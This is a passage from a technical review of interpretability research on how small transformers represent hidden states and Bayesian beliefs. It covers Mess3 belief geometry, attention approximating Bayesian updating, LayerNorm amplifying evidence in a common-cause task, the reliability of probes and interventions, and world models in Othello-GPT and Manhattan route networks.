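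Shai and colleagues found this geometry when they fitted their regression to the activations of all the layers joined into one list, but not when they fitted it to the last layer or any other single layer. They then measured the distance between each pair of beliefs in the network's representation and compared these distances with those between the ideal beliefs and those between the corresponding next-token forecasts. The distances between ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95), and those between forecasts accounted for 31%. For Mess3, both comparisons gave a close match, as expected.

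This fits their hypothesis about the combined layers: the last layer only has to predict the next token, so a network can discard other distinctions before then but keep them in earlier layers, where later positions can read them.

The comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because Shai and colleagues obtained the network's representation from a linear map fitted to beliefs. Joining the layers also gave the regression several times as many activations. Still, a linear map cannot recover distinctions that the activations lack, and the error fell as the network's loss approached the best possible value. This is the study's strongest evidence that training to predict the next token produces states with information about the more distant future.

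### How attention approximates Bayesian updating

Piotrowski and colleagues tested their account of how attention restricts belief updating by training one-layer networks on many versions of Mess3 and recording the activations after attention and again after the MLP.

Their restricted update gives the best belief that attention can construct by adding up separate contributions from each token:

constrained belief = π + Σ [P(current state | token s alone) − π].

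Here π is the belief before any observation, which is 1/3 for each state, and the sum runs over every token s seen so far. Each token contributes a correction that does not depend on the other tokens. In Mess3, the correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x for each step back in the text, where x is the probability of moving to one particular other state.

In one of their versions, x is 0.15 and each state emits its favoured token with probability 0.6. A single A then raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 0.147, and an A two steps earlier adds 0.081.

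| Tokens seen | Exact probability of state A | Constrained value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A long run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained value is too high because each A counts as fresh evidence, even when earlier As have already made state A likely. With the settings of the original Mess3 experiment, two As would give 1.29, which is too large to be a probability.

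The trained networks largely matched the formula. The vectors that attention copied from earlier positions formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weight on each position depended almost entirely on its distance and shrank at the expected rate as distance grew. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs, which the MLP then warped into the fractal of exact beliefs. Simplex points out that these pictures came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Unlike the regression in the first study, this method does not use the ideal beliefs, so the shapes could not have come from fitting the activations to them.

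Piotrowski and colleagues had already noticed the exponential decay when they proposed that attention was computing constrained beliefs, so the decay is not an independent test of the idea. Versions of Mess3 in which x is greater than 1/3 provide a better test. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, and a token's influence should change sign with every step back. At the extreme, x = 0.5, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was just in state A is evidence that it is not there now. One head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse and formed an incomplete geometry, while networks with two heads found the expected solution, in which the heads push in opposite directions.

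The match was closest when states emitted their favoured token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and worse outside that range. The embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the one predicted, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. They also have no formula for how the MLP turns a rough sum into something close to Bayes's rule.

### Several hidden factors at once

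The generators in the 2024 study had three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) has since reported belief geometry in more realistic text, but the number of possible hidden states remains a problem. A document has a language, a topic, an author and much else, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of these attributes.

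A network could save space by keeping a separate belief about each factor. Suppose a text is in English or French and is formal or informal, and that the two are independent. If English has a probability of 0.7 and formal a probability of 0.4, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| French | 0.12 | 0.18 |

A joint representation of all four probabilities needs three dimensions, since the last probability follows from the others. A factored representation needs only two, one for language and one for tone, and multiplying the factors' probabilities recovers the full table. In general, a joint representation needs one dimension fewer than the product of the factors' state counts, while a factored representation needs one fewer than the state count for each factor, added together. Two three-state factors need eight dimensions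 jointly and four when factored, and ten such factors need 59,048 jointly and 20 when factored.

The smaller, factored representation loses information when beliefs about the factors are correlated. If a text is either formal English or informal French, with equal probability, the factored representation contains only a probability of 0.5 for each language and 0.5 for each level of formality. It would contain the same probabilities if all four combinations were equally likely.

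In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form transformers use. They ran five generators, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk process described earlier, and combined their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. The network received only the combined token. A factored representation would need 10 dimensions, two for each generator, while a joint one would need 242.

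At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations. By the end, 11 were enough, while a joint representation would have needed 135. Results were similar in a wider network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for a joint representation. They were also similar when each generator influenced those after it in a way that still let an observer keep separate beliefs about them.

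To test whether the factors occupied separate directions, the team varied the output of each generator in turn, holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activations moved. The five counts added up to 14, while the movements together spanned 12 dimensions. The two figures would have been equal if the factors had occupied completely separate directions. They differed by only two, so the overlap was small.

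This finding qualifies the earlier estimate that a model with the lowest possible loss needs about as many dimensions as its generator has states. When the hidden causes separate cleanly, a network can represent beliefs about a very large number of their combinations in few dimensions.

In another experiment, the team replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Separate beliefs about each factor are then no longer enough for perfect prediction, because a token that is very surprising as evidence about one factor is probably noise and should also count less as evidence about the others. At every noise level, the networks' representations first settled into about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, they later expanded into more. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factored representations. Another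 possible explanation is that tracking the factors separately yields the largest early gains in prediction, and the correlations are worth learning only afterwards.

The experiment cannot distinguish beliefs from forecasts the way Random-Random-XOR did, because each factor's belief corresponds exactly to a forecast of that factor's next output. The separation also begins before the network has inferred anything from context, since the trained embeddings, which depend only on the current token, already split it into its five hidden parts. The network never saw those parts, so it must have learned the split from patterns across sequences, but the geometry partly describes the token itself as well as the state behind it.

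### A new generator for every sequence

In all of these experiments the generator's rules stayed fixed, so the network could store them in its weights. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prevented this by drawing a new hidden Markov model for every sequence. Each model had five states and five symbols, and each sequence opened with a header that encoded its model's transition and emission probabilities. To do well, a network had to read the rules from the header and apply them to the symbols that followed.

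On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, the network's entropy (a measure of its uncertainty) differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. A network of the same size without attention had an error of about 0.41 bits at the training length.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions, because two different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, a forecast with a 0.8 chance of rain is as uncertain as one with a 0.8 chance of no rain. They found the full distributions close. But the accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. A second transformer of almost the same size, which they trained for a comparison of network designs, had an error of 0.049 bits, more than 600 times that of the first.

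Agarwal and colleagues also describe the network in one place as predicting the next symbol and in another as trained directly on the posterior over hidden states. If the second description is right, the experiment shows that a transformer can carry out Bayesian updating when trained to do so, but not that predicting text leads a network to do it.

They also trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was still small at the training length of 20 symbols (0.0016 bits), but it rose to 0.56 bits at 30 symbols and 1.79 bits at 50. A network can therefore match Bayes's rule closely at the training length without having learned a rule that works for longer sequences.

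Much of their account of the mechanism comes from a simpler task. The network sees pairs from a secret one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and has to predict the partner of a new input. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain possible and equally likely, so the uncertainty is exactly 3 bits. Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages:

- The first layer gives the inputs nearly perpendicular "key" vectors, which attention uses to find earlier positions. Removing one head in this layer did more damage than removing any other.
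- In the middle layers, attention concentrates on the possibilities that remain.
- In the last layers, the outputs of attention line up along a smooth curve, ordered by how uncertain the correct answer is.

They call this curve a representation of the posterior's entropy. In the matching task, though, the entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so the curve could equally represent that number. In both this task and Mess3, attention collects the evidence and the MLPs do most of the computation that turns it into a belief.

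### Learning and use

The experimenter chooses which variable the regression looks for, and a good fit does not rule out other variables. For example, the Zero-One-Random process produces the same text as a four-state program that chooses its random bit one step early. The four-state program replaces the state SR with two states, and an observer always divides SR's probability equally between them. The beliefs about one program are therefore a linear function of the beliefs about the other, so any activations that fit one set will fit the other equally well. The regression can show that a network encodes the information the two sets share, but not which program the network represents.

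Linear probes may also fit well even when training has contributed little. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on four-state generators with six symbols, varying how clearly the symbols revealed the hidden state. All the networks came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.93 in the clearest condition and 0.78 in the least clear. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens matched or beat both.

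This contrasts with the original Mess3 result, where the error fell during training. The stopping rule may explain some of the difference, because when symbols reveal little about the state, a network can come within 0.02 nats of the ideal loss without tracking the state closely. The choice of generator also matters, because for some generators recent tokens are enough to approximate the ideal belief.

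Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether their network used the beliefs they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the same trained Mess3 network. They shifted its final activations so that the probe's reading moved from one belief to another, and checked whether the network's forecast changed as Bayes's rule requires.

With ordinary regression, the method of the original study, it hardly changed. The average squared error between the new forecast and the correct one was 0.214. The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. For each independent direction in which the activations vary,

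weight = covariance with the belief / variance of the activations.

If the activations barely vary in some direction, even a tiny covariance with the belief produces a large weight. A variance of 0.00000001 and a covariance of 0.000001 give a weight of 100, while a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1 give a weight of 0.2. The regression had found low-variance directions, which worked very well for reading the belief but had almost no effect on the output.

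Emneby and colleagues then used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The new probe read beliefs less accurately, with a squared error of 0.004 compared with 0.0001, but edits along its directions changed the forecasts almost exactly as they should. The error after an edit fell to 0.00195, and a method that searched directly for the most effective directions lowered it only slightly more, to 0.00188. The network's output therefore depends on a plane that encodes beliefs, but the directions found by the most accurate probe were almost at right angles to that plane.

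Abdullah X also found causal effects, even though the probes performed poorly. Replacing a network's activations with their average for a hidden state moved its prediction towards the one appropriate to that state, while using the average for a wrong state did not. The effect was strong when the symbols were clear but much weaker when they were unclear.

These interventions do not distinguish beliefs from forecasts, because in Mess3 any edit that changes one also changes the other. Random-Random-XOR would allow a sharper test, because an edit that changed the belief from "first bit was 0" to "first bit was 1" should leave the next forecast at one half and reverse the forecast after it.

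Such an edit might fail even in a network that tracks beliefs, since later positions can still attend to the original tokens. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in language models given the output of hidden Markov models in their prompts. Replacing the activations at the current position with those from another sequence transferred almost the whole prediction. Replacing only those at the position just before it had almost no effect, but replacing those at the previous four to six positions was often enough. This suggests that the current estimate is mostly at the current position, but that the model rebuilds it at the next token from evidence spread over several positions.

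## A small transformer inferring a hidden common cause

Most of the experiments on hidden Markov models tested networks on the same kinds of sequence they were trained on, so a network could do well by memorising a table of cases. Mohammadpour and Franke, whose study supplied the earlier example of one cause and two effects, left some cases out of training. Their networks could learn how to combine two effects as evidence in some settings, and then had to do this in a setting where they had not been trained to do so.

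### Causes and effects as shuffled tokens

The training text consists of groups of three tokens, with a delimiter between groups, such as "aCb|feD|Zxy". Each group comes from one of three contexts. Each context has the same structure as the earlier example, with one cause (the parent) and two effects (the children). The probability that a child matches the parent is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context.

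Each context has its own six tokens, one for each value of each variable. With the delimiter, the vocabulary has 19 tokens. The program that generates the text picks the three values and shuffles their tokens, so a token's position in the group doesn't indicate whether it stands for a cause or an effect. A network can learn the roles only from which tokens occur together.

The groups are independent, so a perfect predictor needs to track only which variables have already appeared in the current group and the probability of each parent value. With a match probability of p, each child moves the parent's log-odds by λ = log(p/(1 − p)), so two children that agree move them by 2λ.

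| Match probability | λ | Parent positive after one positive child | Parent positive after two positive children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.9 | 0.988 |

After one child, the next token is equally likely to be the parent or the other child. In the 0.8 context, the best forecast after a positive child is 0.40 for a positive parent, 0.10 for a negative parent, 0.34 for a positive second child and 0.16 for a negative one. After two children, only the parent is left, so the best forecast of the next token is the posterior over the cause.

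For each network, Mohammadpour and Franke chose one context in which to withhold this last step. In about a third of that context's groups, both children come before the parent. In those groups, the researchers left the parent out of the loss and blocked later positions from attending to it. The network still learned what a single child in that context implies about the parent, and it learned from the other two contexts how to combine the evidence from two children. But it was not trained on what two children in the held-out context imply together.

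### Training and behaviour

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 networks, with 15 random starting points for each choice of held-out context. Each network had two layers, one attention head per layer, 16 activations per position and 4,051 parameters, whereas GPT-3 had about 43 million times as many parameters.

Every ten training steps, the researchers compared the network's forecasts with the exact Bayesian ones on a fixed validation set, and they kept the version that came closest. The median selected version came from step 8,450 of 20,000. On the trained cases, this is much the same as keeping the version with the lowest loss. But if the comparison also covered the held-out cases, it would have favoured versions that happened to generalise well. The results show what this kind of training can produce at its best step, which may not be the final one.

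On the held-out cases, the networks' error was about ten times their average error, though still far below that of a random baseline. They were especially good at predicting which variable came next. Their other forecasts also matched the structure of the data. Swapping the order of two observed tokens made almost no difference. Once the parent had appeared, changing one child's value barely affected the forecast for the other, as it should. Changing the parent's value shifted the forecast by 0.56 on average, close to the ideal 0.60.

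### How attention combines two effects

The first stage of the mechanism is in the embeddings. Mohammadpour and Franke split each token's embedding into a part for its variable, a part for its value and a remainder for the interaction between the two. The variable part was by far the largest. The value part moved all the positive tokens in a context one way and all the negative tokens the other way. A child's positive and negative tokens were furthest apart in the 0.9 context and closest in the 0.7 context, so the embeddings already reflected how strong each piece of evidence was. The remainder mostly set the parent apart from the two children, which behaved alike.

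Attention then combines the tokens. To find out which layer did this, Mohammadpour and Franke replaced one layer's attention output at the last token with the output from a run on a different group. Only one of the two layers mattered in each network, the first in 31 networks and the second in the other 14. The attention weights in that layer depended only on the tokens' positions, so attention could not pick out the informative tokens.

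The resulting activations were almost exactly the sum of one contribution from each token, independent of the other token. Mohammadpour and Franke measured the size of each contribution relative to the activations for the same token on its own. A ratio of 1 would mean the network adds the tokens' separate activations, and a ratio of 0.5 would mean it averages them. The mean ratios were between 0.54 and 0.57 in every context, so the network roughly averages them.

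Averaging is a good way to identify the missing variable. The variable parts of the three embeddings resemble arrows from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The arrows add up to zero, so averaging any two gives an arrow half as long that points directly away from the third. After two tokens, the activations therefore indicate which variable has yet to appear. This was almost exactly true in the held-out context too, which explains why the networks predicted the right variable there.

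Averaging the values loses information. If a positive child contributes +1 along the value direction and a negative child contributes −1, two positive children average to +1, the same as one. A positive and a negative child average to 0. Mohammadpour and Franke call the value direction the belief coordinate. The coordinate encodes only the sign of the evidence, so it can be −1, 0 or +1, whereas the correct log-odds can be −2λ, −λ, 0, λ or 2λ.

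This limits what a linear probe could read at this point in the network. Each child in a pair contributes about 0.55 times as much as it does alone, so a probe scaled correctly for pairs would overestimate the evidence from a single child by a factor of about 1.8. The variable part of the activations also encodes the number of children, but the strength of the belief depends on the product of the sign and the number, and a linear probe can only add them.

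### How normalisation restores the strength of the evidence

The multiplication happens mostly in layer normalisation (LayerNorm), the last step before the output. This standard operation subtracts the mean from a list of activations, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed adjustment learned in training. If the activations shrink overall, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, so any component that has not shrunk comes out larger.

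This happens when a second child agrees with the first. The belief coordinate stays the same, but the variable part, which makes up much of the activations, shrinks because the two variables partly cancel. If LayerNorm measured only the variable part, the length would halve and the belief would double, exactly as Bayes's rule requires. In the trained networks, other components also contribute to the length and don't shrink in the same way. Mohammadpour and Franke found that normalisation still accounted for most of the amplification, and the variable part for most of the shrinkage. They call the effect the accumulation gain.

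Piotrowski and colleagues found that, in networks trained on Mess3, attention counted repeated evidence too heavily and the MLP corrected for this. In this transformer, by contrast, attention does not count the second piece of evidence at all, and the normalisation makes most of the correction.

Larger models also use LayerNorm to adjust confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the final layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B that write into directions with almost no direct effect on any token's score. These neurons make the activations longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number. This makes the forecast less confident but mostly leaves the top-ranked token in place. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed their role by disabling three of them in several versions of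 GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, disabling them affected the spread of the forecasts much more than the loss.

The parallel is only partial, because the neurons in these larger models regulate confidence in general and neither study links them to an estimate of a hidden cause. But both cases show that a network can store the direction of an estimate and its strength in different places, so a researcher who examines only one direction in the activations could miss one of the two.

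### Why the held-out cases fall short

In the held-out context, the networks' log-odds for the parent were correct after one child but fell short of 2λ after two children that agreed. The belief coordinate behaved as it did in the other contexts, so the error came from the amplification. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the square of LayerNorm's divisor dropped only 67% as much between one child and two in the held-out context as it did in the trained contexts.

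A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. If normalisation alone doubled the belief in the trained contexts, the squared divisor would fall from 1 to 0.25, a drop of 0.75. A drop 67% as large would leave it at about 0.5, and the belief would grow by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. With a match probability of 0.8, the network would then give a positive parent a probability of about 0.88 after two positive children, instead of the correct 0.941.

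The shortfall came from many small differences added together, not from any single component. The outputs of the network's parts were about as large in the held-out context as elsewhere, but they lined up with one another slightly differently. This is plausible for a network whose training never penalised the error. The networks generalised the direction of the evidence almost perfectly, but its strength only in part.

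### Changing the belief and checking two forecasts

None of this shows that the belief coordinate controls the network's forecasts the way a Bayesian estimate would. The earlier interventions on Mess3 could not settle this, because any edit to the belief also determined the next-token forecast. In this experiment, the forecasts of both the parent and the second child, or sibling, depend on the estimate of the cause, and Bayes's rule determines how they must change together.

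The equation, given earlier, is

tanh(sibling log-odds/2) = (2p − 1) tanh(parent log-odds/2).

Mohammadpour and Franke added multiples of a "unit belief", the amount that one child contributes, along the belief coordinate just after attention, then read off the forecasts for the parent and the sibling. They call this a joint dependency intervention. The table shows what Bayes's rule requires in the 0.8 context after one positive child, if each unit changes the parent's log-odds by exactly λ.

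| Unit beliefs added | Probability that the parent is positive | Probability that the sibling is positive |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| +1 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| +2 | 0.985 | 0.791 |

As the additions grow, the parent's probability approaches 1 while the sibling's levels off at 0.8, because the sibling remains uncertain even when the parent is certain. An edit that made all positive tokens more likely would probably not produce this pattern.

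Across all 45 networks and three contexts, adding one unit after a single child shifted the parent's log-odds by slightly less than λ. After two children, the shift was larger by about the same factor as the accumulation gain. The forecast for the sibling stayed close to the value given by Bayes's rule across the range of additions, and was closest in the 0.9 context.

Some of this agreement was bound to occur. A network that predicts well must give probabilities of 0.8 for the parent and 0.68 for the sibling after a positive child, and 0.2 and 0.32 after a negative one, so training fixes the relation between the two forecasts when the coordinate is at +1 or −1. A network could produce these forecasts with two separately learned rules for converting the coordinate into probabilities. The informative results are therefore those beyond this range, because training on single children does not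 determine them. If the sibling's log-odds grew in proportion to the coordinate, the network would give the sibling a 0.82 probability of being positive after one added unit, compared with the correct 0.765.

### Reliability of the intervention

Large edits can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often move activations outside their normal range. This may be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

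In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this could happen by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt they tested. On a pronoun task, they searched for the most effective direction to edit, and 81% to 100% of the successful edits depended mostly on planted pathways of the more detectable kinds. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on neurons working outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted form of the search on a grammar task.

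Mohammadpour and Franke's test is less exposed to this problem because they found the belief coordinate in the networks' ordinary activations, without searching for a direction that gave the desired forecasts. Subtracting one or two units after a positive child also moves the coordinate to 0 or −1, values it takes on ordinary inputs, although it is never 0 after just one child. Adding units moves it beyond its normal range, where the risk remains.

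Their use of a single straight line also matters, because the earlier warning about complicated probes applies to interventions too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that even randomly initialised models scored over 80% on a standard intervention test with non-linear maps.

### Whether the network has found a cause

The belief coordinate works as a Bayesian estimate of the parent's value, but the networks could not have learned that the parent causes both children. Suppose instead that the first child caused the parent and the parent caused the second child, with a match probability of 0.8 at each step. Every combination of values would have the same probability as when the parent causes both children, so the training text would have the same distribution. For example, all three variables would be positive with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 under either structure.

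The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives this as a standard example of causal structures that probabilities alone cannot tell apart. The order of events can settle such cases if no other variables are involved, but Mohammadpour and Franke had shuffled the tokens so that position would not reveal their roles. The data do rule out the possibility that the two children are independent and jointly cause the parent, as rain and a sprinkler jointly wet a lawn. The networks could learn that the parent accounts for the connection between the other two variables, but Mohammadpour and Franke accept that its exact causal role cannot be recovered in their set-up.

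The parent is also less hidden than the causes of ordinary text, because it appears as a token in every group and the networks were trained to predict it directly except in the withheld cases. An estimate of its value is therefore also a forecast of a token that may come next. The intervention shows that this estimate affects the forecast of another variable in the right way. It does not show that a network would form such an estimate if the cause never appeared in the text. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest that future work should use generators with hidden variables that never appear in the text.

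The task also leaves out other parts of Bayesian inference. The parent is always equally likely to be positive or negative, so a network never has to combine new evidence with an unequal starting probability. The two children in a context are equally reliable, so averaging their contributions equally is a good strategy. There are also never more than two children, and with more, the accumulation gain might match the number of agreeing children less accurately. If a parent and three children had variable parts arranged as symmetrically as possible, the cancellation alone would multiply the belief by about 1.73 after two agreeing children and by 3 after three, while Bayes's rule requires 2 and 3.

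Mohammadpour and Franke say their results do not transfer directly to large models. They suggest that large models may also generalise by giving similar embeddings to tokens with similar roles and by approximating Bayes's rule with little computation.

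## Models trained on game moves, routes and orbits

In the common-cause experiment, the cause appeared as a token in every group. A board game transcript, by contrast, lists the moves but not the positions they produce. The position determines which moves are legal, so working it out would help a network predict legal moves. Researchers can calculate the true position after every move and compare it with the network's activations, much as they did with hidden Markov models. But the moves determine the position exactly, so an ideal observer is always certain of it. These studies therefore test whether a network tracks a hidden state, not whether it represents degrees of belief.

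### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change several squares, but the transcript lists only the square where the new disc was placed.

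Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it received no information that the squares form a grid. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy on games that did not begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

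They then probed the activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network but about 26% on an untrained one, so it could not have been computing the board state by itself.

To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had learned only which moves followed the positions in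 its training games would probably have made more errors on those boards.

### A board of "mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe was 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

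A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let black be +1 and white −1, let the turn be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let ownership be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

colour = turn × ownership.

A linear probe can add the turn and the ownership but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even if the activations contain both. A probe may therefore fail only because the network uses different categories from the researcher.

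The new labels also made interventions simpler. Adding a fixed vector to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A similar edit that erased a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 study of Othello-GPT, found that linear probes could recover the board even from a network with one layer.

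The board did not explain everything the network did. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, a network may be able to identify legal moves from simpler clues, such as which squares are still empty. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, averaging 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

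*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. The paper also looked for linear maps to align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations had similarity scores of 73% to 97%, which Yuan and Søgaard regard as strong evidence that the models had learned the same board.

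However, the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many randomly played games, they predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Models might also align well if they shared only a record of the moves and the stage of the game, so the alignment is weaker evidence that they represent a board than the probes and interventions are.

### What counts as a world model

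Li, Viégas and Wattenberg express the idea of a world model as an equation:

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here w is the state of the world, α(w) is the data it produces, f is the network up to some layer, g is a simple function such as a linear probe, and φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. For Othello, the equation means that applying g to the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board.

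Their further conditions are that a model be "learned" and "emergent". Information about who owns each disc counts as learned because it depends on all the captures so far, but information about which squares are empty does not, because a linear function of the list of moves already provides it. The board is also emergent, since different boards can have the same legal moves and so can't be recovered from a list of those moves alone.

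They call a world model causal if it helps determine some aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output. They also define a "local" world model, which works only for some kinds of input, and speculate that this is the most we can expect to find in general-purpose systems. The interventions show that Othello-GPT's model of the board is causal, but the late-game results suggest it is not causally complete.

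This definition covers only the current state and leaves the effects of actions to future work. *World Models* (2026), a survey, uses a more demanding definition, in which a world model captures how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a family of games in terms that make the difference precise. Each game has a starting board, an update rule U and a validation rule V:

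next board = U(move, current board)

legal moves = V(current board).

A network could keep the current board in its activations without storing U or V as a single general rule.

### One rule or many

Othello-GPT has to work out each board from the whole list of moves, whereas a person following a game updates the board after every move. The finished board in the model's late layers is not available to its early layers at the next position, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating move by move would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

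Researchers who examined OthelloGPT's neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably tracks the board with many separate rules of thumb. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the same player. The rule applies only to that part of the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is. Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three layers detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a compact general method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for neurons of this kind.

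A network that uses local rules can still represent the board accurately, since the rules may jointly compute the board. But the local rules are evidence against the idea that the network has discovered the rules of Othello in the form a person would write them down. The representation is not entirely piecemeal, however. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions that encode different squares and owners share some structure.

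### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network knows the state of the world. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A proper test has to compare longer continuations, because two boards may differ only in which moves become illegal much later.

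Transformers were trained on routes between pairs of intersections in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". There were three sets of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths under varying traffic, and random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

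The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. A direction counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability of at least 1%. The distinction test checks whether, given two different states, the network identifies continuations that are legal from only one of them. The researchers also replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones, as a detour would, and checked whether it still reached the destination.

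| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time when none of its turns were replaced. Replacing 1% of its turns at random reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

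Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their method used real streets wherever possible and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

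The compression test is strict because a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The random-walk network scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn and 50% when it covered whole continuations. What it had learned about the map was good enough for most driving but not fully consistent.

An Othello-GPT trained on random games did much better. It scored 98% for compression and 100% for distinction recall, and it completed 97% of games legally when random moves replaced 10% of its own. A version trained on tournament games scored 0%, 27% and 5% on the same measures. Random play and random walks produce more varied situations than skilled play and efficient routes, but the random datasets were also much larger. They had 20 million games against about 140,000, and 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest paths. These results therefore do not separate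 the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Rare errors can also be easy to provoke. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess models against programs that chose legal moves likely to lead the model into an illegal one. Against most of the models, at least one of these programs succeeded from almost all of the 1,000 openings tested.

### The inductive-bias test

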